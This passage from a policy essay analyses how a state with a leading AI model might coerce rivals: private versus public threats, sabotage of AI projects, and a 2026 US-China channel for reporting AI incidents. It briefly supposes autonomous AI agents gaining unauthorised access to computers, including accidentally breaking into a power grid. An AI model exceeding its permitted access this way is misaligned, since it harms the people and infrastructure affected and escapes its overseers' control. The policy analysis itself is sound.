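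*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends roughly this approach for the United States. The government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. It would keep most of its detailed plan classified and publish a short, deliberately vaguer statement for adversaries. The 2022 warning to Russia similarly combined publicity and secrecy.

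Much of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns projects still under way, but the leading state in this scenario already has its model. Sabotaging a training run would delay the next model but leave the current one intact, and the state could keep copies in several places. To remove the threat, the rival would have to destroy much of the computing power that runs the model, or repair its own networks. Sabotage is therefore a better response to a growing lead than to a capability the leading state already has.

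The rival might nevertheless strike because it fears what will come next. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary may hold back from preventive war because it is unsure whether AI can give a state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to gain one, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. They do not consider coercive disclosure, but it would probably weaken the last two doubts by showing that the leading state's programme was working and that the state was willing to use the results against others.

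Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. There is some historical reason to be cautious about the higher estimates. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

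Better protection against spies and hackers could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to hit them with missiles. A rival that could no longer delay a project quietly would have to choose between accepting the other side's lead and starting a war.

### The case for going public

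A public demonstration would let the leader commit himself to attacking if the rival refused. Suppose the rival assigns a probability of 0.9 to the leader having the capability and 0.8 to his using it, so that a private threat fails. If a public commitment made an attack certain to follow a refusal, the chance of harm would rise to 0.9, and the rival would expect to lose 72 by refusing. Conceding in private would lose it 60, so it would concede in public if publicity added less than 12 to that loss. If publicity added more, the rival would refuse, and the commitment would make conflict certain.

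If the rival already assigns a probability of 0.9 to both, the private threat works and making it public only adds danger. The leading state would therefore like to know how much the rival doubts its resolve and how much public humiliation would hurt the rival. It can't observe either directly, and the rival has reasons to misrepresent both.

Protecting allies is another reason to go public. They use much of the same software as the rival, so a flaw that the leading state keeps secret for an attack leaves them exposed too. If the state demonstrated the flaw privately to the rival, the rival would learn of the danger before the allies did. Telling the allies at the same time could reduce this problem, but each additional government that knows increases the risk of a leak.

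Publicity would also warn other rivals, who could then improve their defences. This argument for secrecy is weaker now that companies announce that their models can break into well-defended systems, which gives every government reason to prepare, whether or not anyone has threatened it. Privacy still protects the details of particular attacks, but its main remaining benefit may be allowing the rival to concede without humiliation.

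The leading state might also advertise its lead without demanding anything. Bessent has called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. Statements like this may discourage attacks in general, but because they contain no specific threat that a president could later abandon, they put little pressure on a rival to cancel a particular sale.

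### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a private channel for warnings about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

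The stated purpose of the US-China channel is to report accidents, which is different from coercion. Before the summit, Trump had said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

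Such a channel could matter a great deal after a private threat. If the leading state has just shown its rival that it can enter the rival's power grid, and a company's agents then break into the same grid by accident, the rival could easily mistake the break-in for the threatened attack. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation, but the rival would have reason to doubt it, since a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it came before the rival noticed the break-in or included details that helped the rival stop it.

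Either government could misuse the channel to deliver a threat. The threat would reach the right people, but the other side might then treat later alerts as manipulation, and both governments would lose a way to prevent accidents. By Trager's reasoning, that loss could make the threat more believable, but it would be a large loss to accept for a small demand.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Each side might learn a little about how the other measures dangerous capabilities, which could make a later demonstration easier to judge. But a week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks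 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

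If both governments honour it, the agreement stops a state from making a threat credible by letting an AI system attack automatically when a deadline passes, as in the old idea of giving a computer the power to start a war. With a person in charge, the leader can still change his mind at the last moment, and the rival knows it. It is unclear whether the two governments would count a cyberattack on a power grid as a major military operation.
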